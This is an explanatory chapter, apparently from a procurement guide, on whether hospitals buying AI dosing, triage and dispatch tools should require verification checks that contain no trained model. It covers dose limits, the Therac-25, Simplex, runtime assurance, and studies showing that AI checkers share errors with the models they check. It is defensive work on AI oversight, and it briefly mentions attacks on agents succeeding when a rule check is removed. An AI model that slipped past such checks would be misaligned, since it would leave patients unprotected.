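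## Checks that contain no AI: how they work and what they catch

The most valuable controls in a vendor's risk file still work when the model is wrong and the nurse is busy. Many of these are non-AI checks, which are verification layers that use fixed rules, calculation, formal proof checking or hardware, and no trained model. An example is a pump's built-in limit that blocks any morphine rate above 3 millilitres an hour. A second language model that reviews the first one's answers is not a non-AI check, however good it is.

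A check contains no AI only if no step that runs between the incoming data and the decision to pass or block gets its behavior from training. Giving the same answer every time isn't enough, because a neural network with its randomness switched off does that too. A competent person should also be able, at least in principle, to follow the check's rule by hand and reach the same decision.

### Hard cases for the definition

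Suppose a language model drafts the table of dose limits, a pharmacist checks every line, and the vendor then freezes the table. The pump's check contains no AI, since no model runs when the pump compares a rate with the table, but the table can still contain model mistakes that the pharmacist missed. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules for AI agents, treats every rule that a language model drafts as untrusted until a separate program has checked it for defects. When the researchers left out one of those checks, attacks on the agents succeeded in 2.1% to 14.3% of tests, depending on the test suite.

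A threshold calculated from data also counts as a check without AI if it stays fixed and someone can defend it. A hospital might set its morphine limit just above 99% of the rates it used last year, and a pharmacist can compare that number with the literature. If the software recalculates the limit from new data every night, the check contains a trained model, and a ward that routinely gives too much morphine will gradually raise its own limit.

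A regression that predicts the right rate from age, weight and a blood result is a trained model, even if it has only three coefficients. A pharmacist can do the sum, but can explain a coefficient of 0.7 rather than 0.9 only by saying that 0.7 fitted the data. But the standard formulas for estimating kidney function also began as regressions on patient data. A sensible contract would exclude regressions that the vendor fitted itself and allow published formulas that pharmacists already use by hand. The distinction is partly a matter of convenience, but clinicians have had years to learn where the published formulas go wrong.

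Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, counts as a check that contains no AI even if an AI wrote the proof, because its small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program and a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy, because Lean could verify a proof that the infusion tool never exceeds its dose limit even if the limit is ten times too high.

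A check that uses fixed logic still contains AI if it depends on a model for its input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to prepare the input for logic-based checks. The method wrongly passed 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 had altered the text instead of copying it to the checker.

### Hardware interlocks and the Therac-25

A hardware interlock physically prevents a dangerous action unless a condition is met. For example, a microwave oven can't run with its door open. The best-known argument for interlocks comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, though AECL had installed only eleven of the machines.

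The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored its electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not justify that figure.

In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software missed part of the change, leaving some settings in one mode and some in the other, and it had no check that compared them. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. Such pauses were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put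 the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The patient died five months later. Another patient received an overdose at the same clinic in April and died within three weeks.

Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same bug that killed Therac-25 patients in Texas. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students used it. The physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance there. Such close comparisons are rare in accident history, but Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause. They also describe poor software engineering and a manufacturer that kept telling hospitals an overdose was impossible.

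An interlock can also be too slow. The Therac-25 had one that shut off the beam after 0.3 seconds, but by then the patient had received the overdose. AECL, the manufacturer, later added a circuit that stops the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The machine's radiation sensors had also failed at the overdose's high intensity and given a low reading, so engineers need to test a check at values far outside the normal range.

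The fuses that tripped in Chicago kept the bug from causing harm but also hid it, and nobody looked for the cause until after the deaths in Texas. A buyer should therefore require the vendor to log and investigate every time such a check trips. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so the hospital should ask whether the pump's interlock would still work if the pump's software crashed.

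### Dose limits and independent recalculation

Many infusion pumps now carry a library of limits for each drug. Staff can confirm and override a soft limit, but they can't override a hard one. The simplest limit sets a permitted range, and another kind restricts how far a rate can change in one step.

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well range limits catch pump programming errors. For a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki, the researchers set each upper limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed the pumps with deliberate mistakes. The limits caught all 32 tenfold errors and raised no alerts for the 32 usual doses, but they caught only 38 of 64 twofold and fivefold errors (59%) and 24 of 98 mix-ups between two drugs' rates (24%).

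The smaller errors got through because the resulting doses would have been correct for other patients. For a 1 kg baby on fentanyl, the limit was 0.44 millilitres an hour. Doubling a usual rate of 0.4 set off an alert, but doubling a rate of 0.1 did not, because 0.2 is an ordinary rate for a baby who needs more of the drug.

A smart pump's dose limits can't protect patients if staff bypass them. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,738 infusions from 2023 in Bogotá. Staff ran 34% of them in a basic mode that doesn't use the drug library, which contains the limits. The pumps still blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit, including one to give the sedative midazolam at 200 milligrams an hour when the maximum was 15. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal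 care* found that 11–16% of infusions ran without the limits, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids the nurses used.

A pump with no link to the prescription also can't detect when a normal-looking rate differs from the one the doctor ordered. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital-wide study by Husch and colleagues that found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. Those researchers estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of the errors.

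Independent recalculation closes part of this gap. A separate program calculates the rate from the prescription and compares it with the tool's recommendation. The Helsinki hospital's record system already does this calculation by multiplying the prescribed dose by the patient's weight and dividing by the drug's concentration. For a 3.5 kg baby prescribed 1 microgram of fentanyl per kilogram an hour, from a solution of 10 micrograms per millilitre, the answer is 0.35 millilitres an hour. The program has to take the weight from the original record. If it uses the AI tool's summary instead, it may repeat the tool's mistake and fail to detect it.

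### Simplex and runtime assurance

If a later version of the infusion tool set the pump itself, the hospital would need more than a limit, because something has to run the infusion after the check rejects the model's rate. The Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", is designed for this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but offers no guarantees, a simple one that engineers can trust, and a decision module that switches between them. A second copy of the model would be a poor substitute for the simple controller, because redundant copies can share the same faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

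For an infusion, the simple controller could deliver a fixed rate. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests a similar "safe mode" for automatic infusions, which would hold a fixed rate within set limits and sound loud alarms for staff.

The decision module has to look ahead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one design in which the module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over. The module lets the complex controller continue only if the simple one could still keep the system safe. This check works only while the decision module and the simple controller are both running. If they share an operating system with the model's software, one crash could disable all three.

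A system that has broken no safety rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, *C*_A, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule. But it is outside the safe set, *C*_S, the smaller set of states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The switch has to happen while the system is still in *C*_S. For morphine, that means acting early, because the drug already in the body keeps working after the pump stops.

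Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism monitors an untrusted controller and overrides it when necessary. The untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He didn't respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls, so a system that could only warn him would not have helped. An automatic system leveled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

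ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies runtime assurance to drones. An input manager validates the data, and a safety monitor compares the system's behavior with a trigger threshold set inside the limits of safe operation. If the behavior crosses the threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. The designer has to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.

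Suppose a monitor tracks a morphine patient's breathing, which must not fall below 8 breaths a minute. If an overdose lowers the rate by one breath a minute every five minutes, and recovery takes 15 minutes, the alarm threshold has to be at least 11. Healthy adults at rest may breathe only 12 times a minute, so the designer has little room to raise the threshold further without causing false alarms.

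F3269 also defines coverage as the situations in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the hospital has fresh data for 90% of infusions and a pharmacist can respond in time for 80%, the check covers between 70% and 80% of infusions, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

An important advantage for buyers is that the vendor doesn't have to reverify the safety mechanism whenever the model changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The table applies each design to an infusion.

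| Design | What it needs to know | How fast it must act | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | A physical quantity, such as the pump motor's speed | Before a harmful amount of drug flows | Motor held at or below its maximum safe speed, with an alarm |
| Range or change limit | Drug, concentration, proposed rate and, for a change limit, current rate | Before the nurse can confirm the rate | Last approved rate continues for a limited time and a pharmacist is called |
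| Independent recalculation | Prescription, concentration, weight and any blood results the rule uses | Before confirmation, and again when a new result arrives | Same, with an urgent call if the current rate is now too high |
| Simplex | The patient's condition and how it will change under each controller | While the simple controller can still keep the patient safe | Simple controller runs the pump |
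| Runtime assurance under F3269 | Validated data, trigger threshold and outer bounds | Early enough to allow for the whole recovery time | Recovery function selected by a fixed order of priority |

### Which of the 50 dangerous errors get through

Suppose the hospital sets a fixed range for each drug, and these limits catch 40 of the infusion tool's 50 dangerous errors a year. The errors they catch are mostly large, such as a misplaced decimal point. The 10 they miss are rates that would be right for another patient, such as 3 millilitres of morphine an hour for someone whose failing kidneys allow only 1.

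Language models may be especially prone to these errors. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on questions where changing the patient's details altered whether a safety rule applied. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% on the ordinary questions to 45.1% on the changed ones. The models often mentioned the new detail in their explanations but gave answers that didn't account for it. Fixed limits could therefore catch less than the assumed 80%.

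Say that six of the remaining 10 errors ignore failing kidneys, two ignore a low body weight, and two have some other cause, such as a second sedative. The hospital adds a cap for each patient:

maximum rate = (dose limit per kg × weight × kidney factor) ÷ concentration

If the limit is 0.04 milligrams per kilogram an hour (an invented figure) and the solution contains 1 milligram per millilitre, the cap for a 75 kg patient is 3 millilitres an hour. A kidney factor of 0.5 for failing kidneys lowers the cap to 1.5 millilitres an hour, so the rule blocks the recommendation of 3. The rule can also run whenever a blood result arrives. The morphine patient's existing rate of 2 millilitres an hour would then exceed the cap, and the system would alert a pharmacist before the tool recommended anything.

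In principle, the new rule catches eight of the 10. But any error in the weight or the blood result makes the cap wrong too. If someone enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, the cap rises from 2.8 to almost 6.2. The fixed limit of 3 would still apply, which is a good reason to keep both limits. The usual blood test for kidney function can also lag a day or more behind a sudden decline, so even a fresh result can produce a cap that is too high.

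Bad data will probably be more common among the dangerous errors than among patients in general, because it is one of the reasons the tool makes mistakes. If bad data causes two of the eight errors, the tool and the rule will both be wrong in those cases, and the rule will catch the other six. That leaves four dangerous errors a year out of the original 50.

The hospital also has to count false alarms. If the two checks wrongly block 1% of the other 49,950 recommendations, staff will see about 500 false blocks a year and 46 correct ones, or about 11 false alarms for each dangerous error caught. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the numbers of false and correct blocks would be roughly equal.

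### Fixed rules in practice

Checks in real use can perform much worse than this. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) tested a hospital's existing rule-based checker on real prescriptions. The checker caught 67.6% of the errors, and 47.9% of its alerts were false. The researchers' own AI method caught 70.3% of the errors, and 25.7% of its alerts were false. Buyers shouldn't assume that a check without AI is more accurate.

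Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, ran five language models' clinical outputs through five gates of fixed rules. Without the gates, 6.5% to 72.5% of outputs violated the safety rules, depending on the model and the test set. When the system withheld suspect outputs and referred users to a clinician, at most 6% of outputs reached users with a violation. On one test set, a version that only blocked violations stopped 10.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs and 81% of those from Qwen 7B, a small open model. The same rules therefore remain valid when the model changes, but they can block too many outputs for the system to be workable.

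An answer could follow the rules and still be clinically wrong. A physician reviewed 30 of a larger model's outputs that the gates had allowed and rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. All five involved faulty clinical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result. The sample was small and had only one reviewer, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of potentially harmful outputs is 7% to 34%. Some of the gates also rely on a form in which the model reports its own confidence and any missing information. This self-reporting wouldn't count as a non-AI check, and a model that fails to detect missing information won't report it.

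Fixed rules have done better with AI agents, whose actions are easier to specify than clinical advice. In *NOMOS*, checks on agents' actions cut policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% in one set of tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in another, and each check took microseconds. *Soteria* (2026) checks the whole plan before the agent starts. A language model writes the plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan can't get stuck, that it meets each tool's conditions for use, and that every possible path through it complies with the policy. If the proof fails, the plan doesn't run. The guarantee depends on correct descriptions of what each tool does.

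### A check can enforce only what someone has specified

Doses, speeds and pressures suit non-AI checks because they are numbers with limits that people can write down. Diagnoses are much harder to check. A rule can reject a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a patient who has no prostate, but it can't establish that a breathless patient has pneumonia rather than a blood clot. Vague instructions are also hard to check, and *interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example.

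Even a check that applies simple dosing rules can fail when its input is free text. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that applied label limits for two common painkillers to 230 consumer questions. It could process only 38 (16.5%), and it got 13 of those right. The limits were clear, but people described their doses in too many different ways. The eight language models in the study could answer every question, but they approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited. An infusion tool can avoid much of this difficulty by sending the check a drug code and a number instead of a sentence.

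For some policies, no program can decide in every case whether an output breaks the rules. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a guard that blocks every violation of such a policy must also block infinitely many acceptable outputs. Restricting the possible outputs can avoid this problem. A morphine rate from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 has only 101 possible values, so the hospital could list which ones to allow for a given patient.

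Even then, whoever writes the rules can leave out a hazard. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions, rather than from coding errors. If nobody writes a rule about a second sedative, a check that runs exactly as written will still miss that danger every time.

### What the specification should say

For the infusion tool, the hospital could write these terms into the contract:

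- The vendor lists the hazards that the check covers and those it doesn't. Here it covers rates above the fixed limit or the patient's own cap, but not the wrong choice of drug. If the vendor relies on the check for a lower IEC 62304 software safety class, it says so.
- The check takes the weight and kidney result directly from the hospital's records, with their dates and units, and never from the model's output. If either is missing or too old, it blocks the recommendation.
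- The check can block a rate, and only a pharmacist can release it. Staff can't avoid the check by choosing another mode. If the check itself stops working, the tool shows no rate.
- A block takes effect before the nurse can confirm the rate. The contract names the safe state for each drug and how long it may last.
- The check wrongly blocks no more than 1 in 1,000 acceptable recommendations. The hospital measures this during the silent trial and again when the model changes.
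- The vendor supplies its test cases and results, including values just above and below each limit. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that fixed rules give consistent decisions but not necessarily correct ones, and recommends tests that cover every rule, scenarios from independent authors and mutation tests. In a mutation test, someone deliberately breaks a rule, for example by changing a limit from 3 to 30, to see whether the other tests notice.
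- The vendor logs every block, including correct ones, and investigates repeated blocks for the same cause.
- The hospital's pharmacists own the limits. Two of them approve each change in writing, and a vendor update can't alter a limit without their approval.

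## Should buyers require a check that contains no AI?

A vendor that receives such a specification may offer a second language model instead. That model could read the nurse's notes as well as the numbers, and the hospital wouldn't have to maintain a table of limits. A hospital that still wants a non-AI check needs a reason. The argument for requiring one has four premises:

1. AI checkers tend to miss the errors that the checked model makes.
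2. A non-AI check fails for different reasons, which people can analyze.
3. People can write the worst hazards as rules.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost in false alarms, delay and lost function.

### Do AI checkers miss the same errors?

Suppose the infusion tool makes 50 dangerous errors a year, and an AI checker whose mistakes are independent of the tool's catches 90% of them. Five get through. If instead the checker has the same weakness that causes half of the tool's errors, perhaps because both models fail to account for poor kidney function, it misses all 25 of those and catches 90% of the other 25, so about 28 get through. A vendor that had tested the checker only on errors planted by its own staff could advertise a 90% catch rate in both cases.

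If the models share a fraction *s* of the errors, 50 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1] errors get through. In the earlier example, the fixed limits and patient caps together let through four. Even a checker that caught 99% of the unshared errors would do as well only if the models shared less than about 7% of all the errors.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When a model graded others against its own answers, it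 overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct.

The hospital can't use the 60% figure directly in its calculation, because the figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. If a checker erred on 40% of the questions that the first model got wrong, and matched the first model's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would repeat 24% of the first model's errors.

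Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Their measure builds on an older formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each option.

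They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge favored models similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small model from its own family as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish its cause, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

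Those models are now old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation, *ρ*:

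effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

For these three judges, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open-weight judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5.

The same correlation gives a rough estimate of how often a checker would miss an error. If two models each err 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, each will be wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). At that rate, 30 of the infusion tool's 50 dangerous errors would get past the checker, slightly more than in the invented example. A dose checker might do better because it can be wrong without making the same mistake as the tool, whereas two judges with only two options must make the same mistake whenever both are wrong.

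Buying the checker from another company is a weak remedy. In the same study, leading models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But those open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, so a checker like that could object to about a third of the tool's good recommendations. A different kind of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized "decision model". Some of those errors may have been cases where the human graders disagreed or used unwritten conventions.

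Having a model check its own work is probably the worst arrangement. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six small models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. Larger models may do better, but a buyer should find out whether a vendor's "independent reviewer" is the same model with a different prompt.

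AI checkers can still be useful. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on whether long outputs met specific written requirements. The best scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding tasks, about the same as the human annotators. Reviews by different models can also complement each other. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. Some of the study's records were unreliable, and the other company's model may simply have been better at reviewing.

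The premise therefore tends to hold, but none of these studies measured how many dosing errors two models share. Until a vendor has measured this for its own product, the hospital shouldn't accept a calculation that assumes the models' errors are independent.

### Do fixed checks fail for different reasons?

Separately written programs that contain no AI can share errors too. Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

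Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight versions failed together.

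About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the results wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

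Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application and that their result didn't mean multiple versions never work. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and the pair complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

Knight and Leveson's experiment refutes the idea that two programs fail independently just because different people wrote them, but it weakens the case for a dose limit much less. The 27 programs all had to solve the same problem, and several programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts. A dose limit only has to check whether a number is above a ceiling, not work out the right rate for a patient. People can also find and fix mistakes in a dose limit. Knight and Leveson located and corrected all 45 faults in their programs, whereas a language model has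 no line of code that someone could correct to fix how it handles patients with failing kidneys.

But fixed rules also fail in typical ways. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant for staff admitting patients that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a record. Another alert warned physicians about a medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part of it. Someone who understood the ward's work could have found both mistakes by reading the rules.

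Testing alone can't prove that a model and its check fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Even the hospital's more modest target is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the tool and its check together let through no more than four dangerous errors in 50,000 recommendations, the hospital would need about 37,500 cases in which no dangerous error got through.

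The hospital should instead have the vendor list everything the model and the check share, including data sources, servers, power and the people who wrote the requirements. If both use the patient's recorded weight, for example, having a nurse weigh the patient again removes that common cause of failure, which more testing wouldn't do.

### Can people write the worst hazards as rules?

Doses are easy to limit by rule, but a radiology triage tool is harder to check that way. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. Nobody can write a rule that describes every bleed, which is why the hospital wanted a trained model.

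A hospital can't write a rule that identifies a bleed, but it can still use a rule to limit the harm when the tool misses one. After a miss, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and the patient gets worse while waiting, so the rule should limit the wait. For example, any head scan that nobody has read within 60 minutes could go to the top of the list, whatever the tool concluded.

The same approach works for an assistant that listens to emergency calls and suggests how urgent they are. A fixed rule can't reliably recognize a dying patient from a caller's words, but it can stop the assistant from ending a call or lowering the priority the dispatcher set. In each case, the buyer looks for a number, a time or a permission that a rule can check before a wrong output causes an injury.

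An AI checker might still detect a danger that no rule covers, such as a second sedative mentioned in a nurse's note. That is a good reason to add an AI checker while keeping the rules. The infusion tool's rules miss four dangerous errors a year, and the checker might catch one or two of them. The checker shouldn't be able to release a rate that a rule has blocked, because the rule would then be no more reliable than the checker.

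### Are the false alarms worth it?

The high override rates for drug alerts are the best argument against adding more rules. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems. It also describes a medical center where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%.

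Physicians who override an alert may still follow its advice. In Alanazi and colleagues' study, the two most common reasons for an override were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they would do what the alert advised.

Staff may also pay more attention to narrower alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 alerts, many of them about maximum single doses, and found that physicians accepted 71% to 78%. These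 studies come from different hospitals, so the narrower scope may not explain the lower override rates.

These figures are strong evidence against adding another warning to the nurse's screen, but weaker evidence against a hard block, which a busy nurse can't dismiss. The main drawback of a hard block is that it takes up the pharmacist's time and makes the patient wait when it is wrong.

If the infusion tool's rules wrongly block 1% of acceptable recommendations, as assumed earlier, the pharmacist handles about 546 blocks a year, including the correct ones. At 12 minutes each, that takes about 109 hours. In the earlier risk estimate, nurses confirmed 20 of the 50 dangerous errors each year, and those 20 seriously harmed two patients. If the rules let through only four dangerous errors a year and nurses confirm the same share of them, serious harm falls to about one patient every six years.

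The false blocks can also harm patients, for example by delaying pain relief. The rules would do more harm than good if more than about one false block in 270 seriously harmed someone. If the rules wrongly blocked only 0.1% of acceptable recommendations, the break-even point would be about one in 27. The hospital should therefore estimate how much harm a delay would cause for each drug. A limit that makes sense for morphine could be dangerous for a drug that supports blood pressure, unless someone can release the dose within a minute or two.

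### Human review as the alternative

People are more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI if they see it before making their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. This weakens the argument, which a vendor may make, that the nurse already provides a check without AI. A competent nurse can still notice hazards that nobody wrote into a rule, and can ask the patient a question.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest effect, which comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.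 The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital. Readers could trust a tool even more if it were seldom wrong.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did. According to NEJM Clinician, physicians offered suggestions with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those offered error-free ones.

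Experience sometimes protects people from wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often. A hospital can't assume that a new nurse on a night shift will respond like an experienced physician in an experiment.

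People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and the AI's explanations don't reliably help. This is a serious problem for the infusion tool, because checking a rate for a patient with failing kidneys takes more work than accepting the number on the screen.

A buyer can expect a reviewer to catch an error only if the reviewer has enough time to work out an answer before the pump starts. The reviewer also needs the blood result, weight and current rate from the original record, because the model's summary may leave out the fact it overlooked. They must also be able to refuse the rate without a manager's approval or a penalty for slowing the ward down. A nurse with 30 seconds and a confirm button doesn't meet these conditions.

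The best protection against automation bias is for the reviewer to decide on an acceptable range before seeing the tool's rate. At 12 minutes each, doing this for all 50,000 recommendations would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time pharmacists, and the hospital would have little reason to buy the tool. Doing it only for the 1,000 recommendations for patients with failing kidneys, where fixed limits work least well, would take a manageable 200 hours.

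### What official bodies recommend

The clearest official position is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in the United States and six allied countries. The guidance covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic controls. It warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

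The agencies recommend that operators first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. Operators that use AI should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They should also limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and get control over when AI features can be turned off. The most useful recommendation for vendors is to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

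The guidance supports non-AI checks, but it doesn't require one for every output, and all of it is voluntary. An infusion pump fits its definition of operational technology, although the agencies mostly have industrial operators in mind. The vendor's argument that its tool only advises the nurse, who makes the safety decision, would be weak because the agencies list false information given to human decision makers among the dangers.

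The guidance also shows why a contract has to define "AI". It defines the term broadly enough to include some fixed logic, such as the simple programs that run industrial controllers and some automatic safety shutdown systems. Under that definition, a clause requiring a check "without AI" might rule out the dose limit, so the hospital should write "no trained model" instead.

A buyer who wants a check that contains no AI has to ask for it, because the US procurement memoranda don't say that a fail-safe must work without AI. Safety standards for AI in this field are also still immature. CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. Older standards, such as IEC 62304 and ASTM's drone standard, already give credit for separate safeguards.

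### Four policies, tested on three products

A buyer could require a non-AI check in every product, require one wherever the buyer can specify the hazard, accept any check the vendor has shown to be independent, or let the vendor decide. The table shows the likely results of each policy.

| Policy | Infusion tool | Radiology triage tool | Emergency call assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
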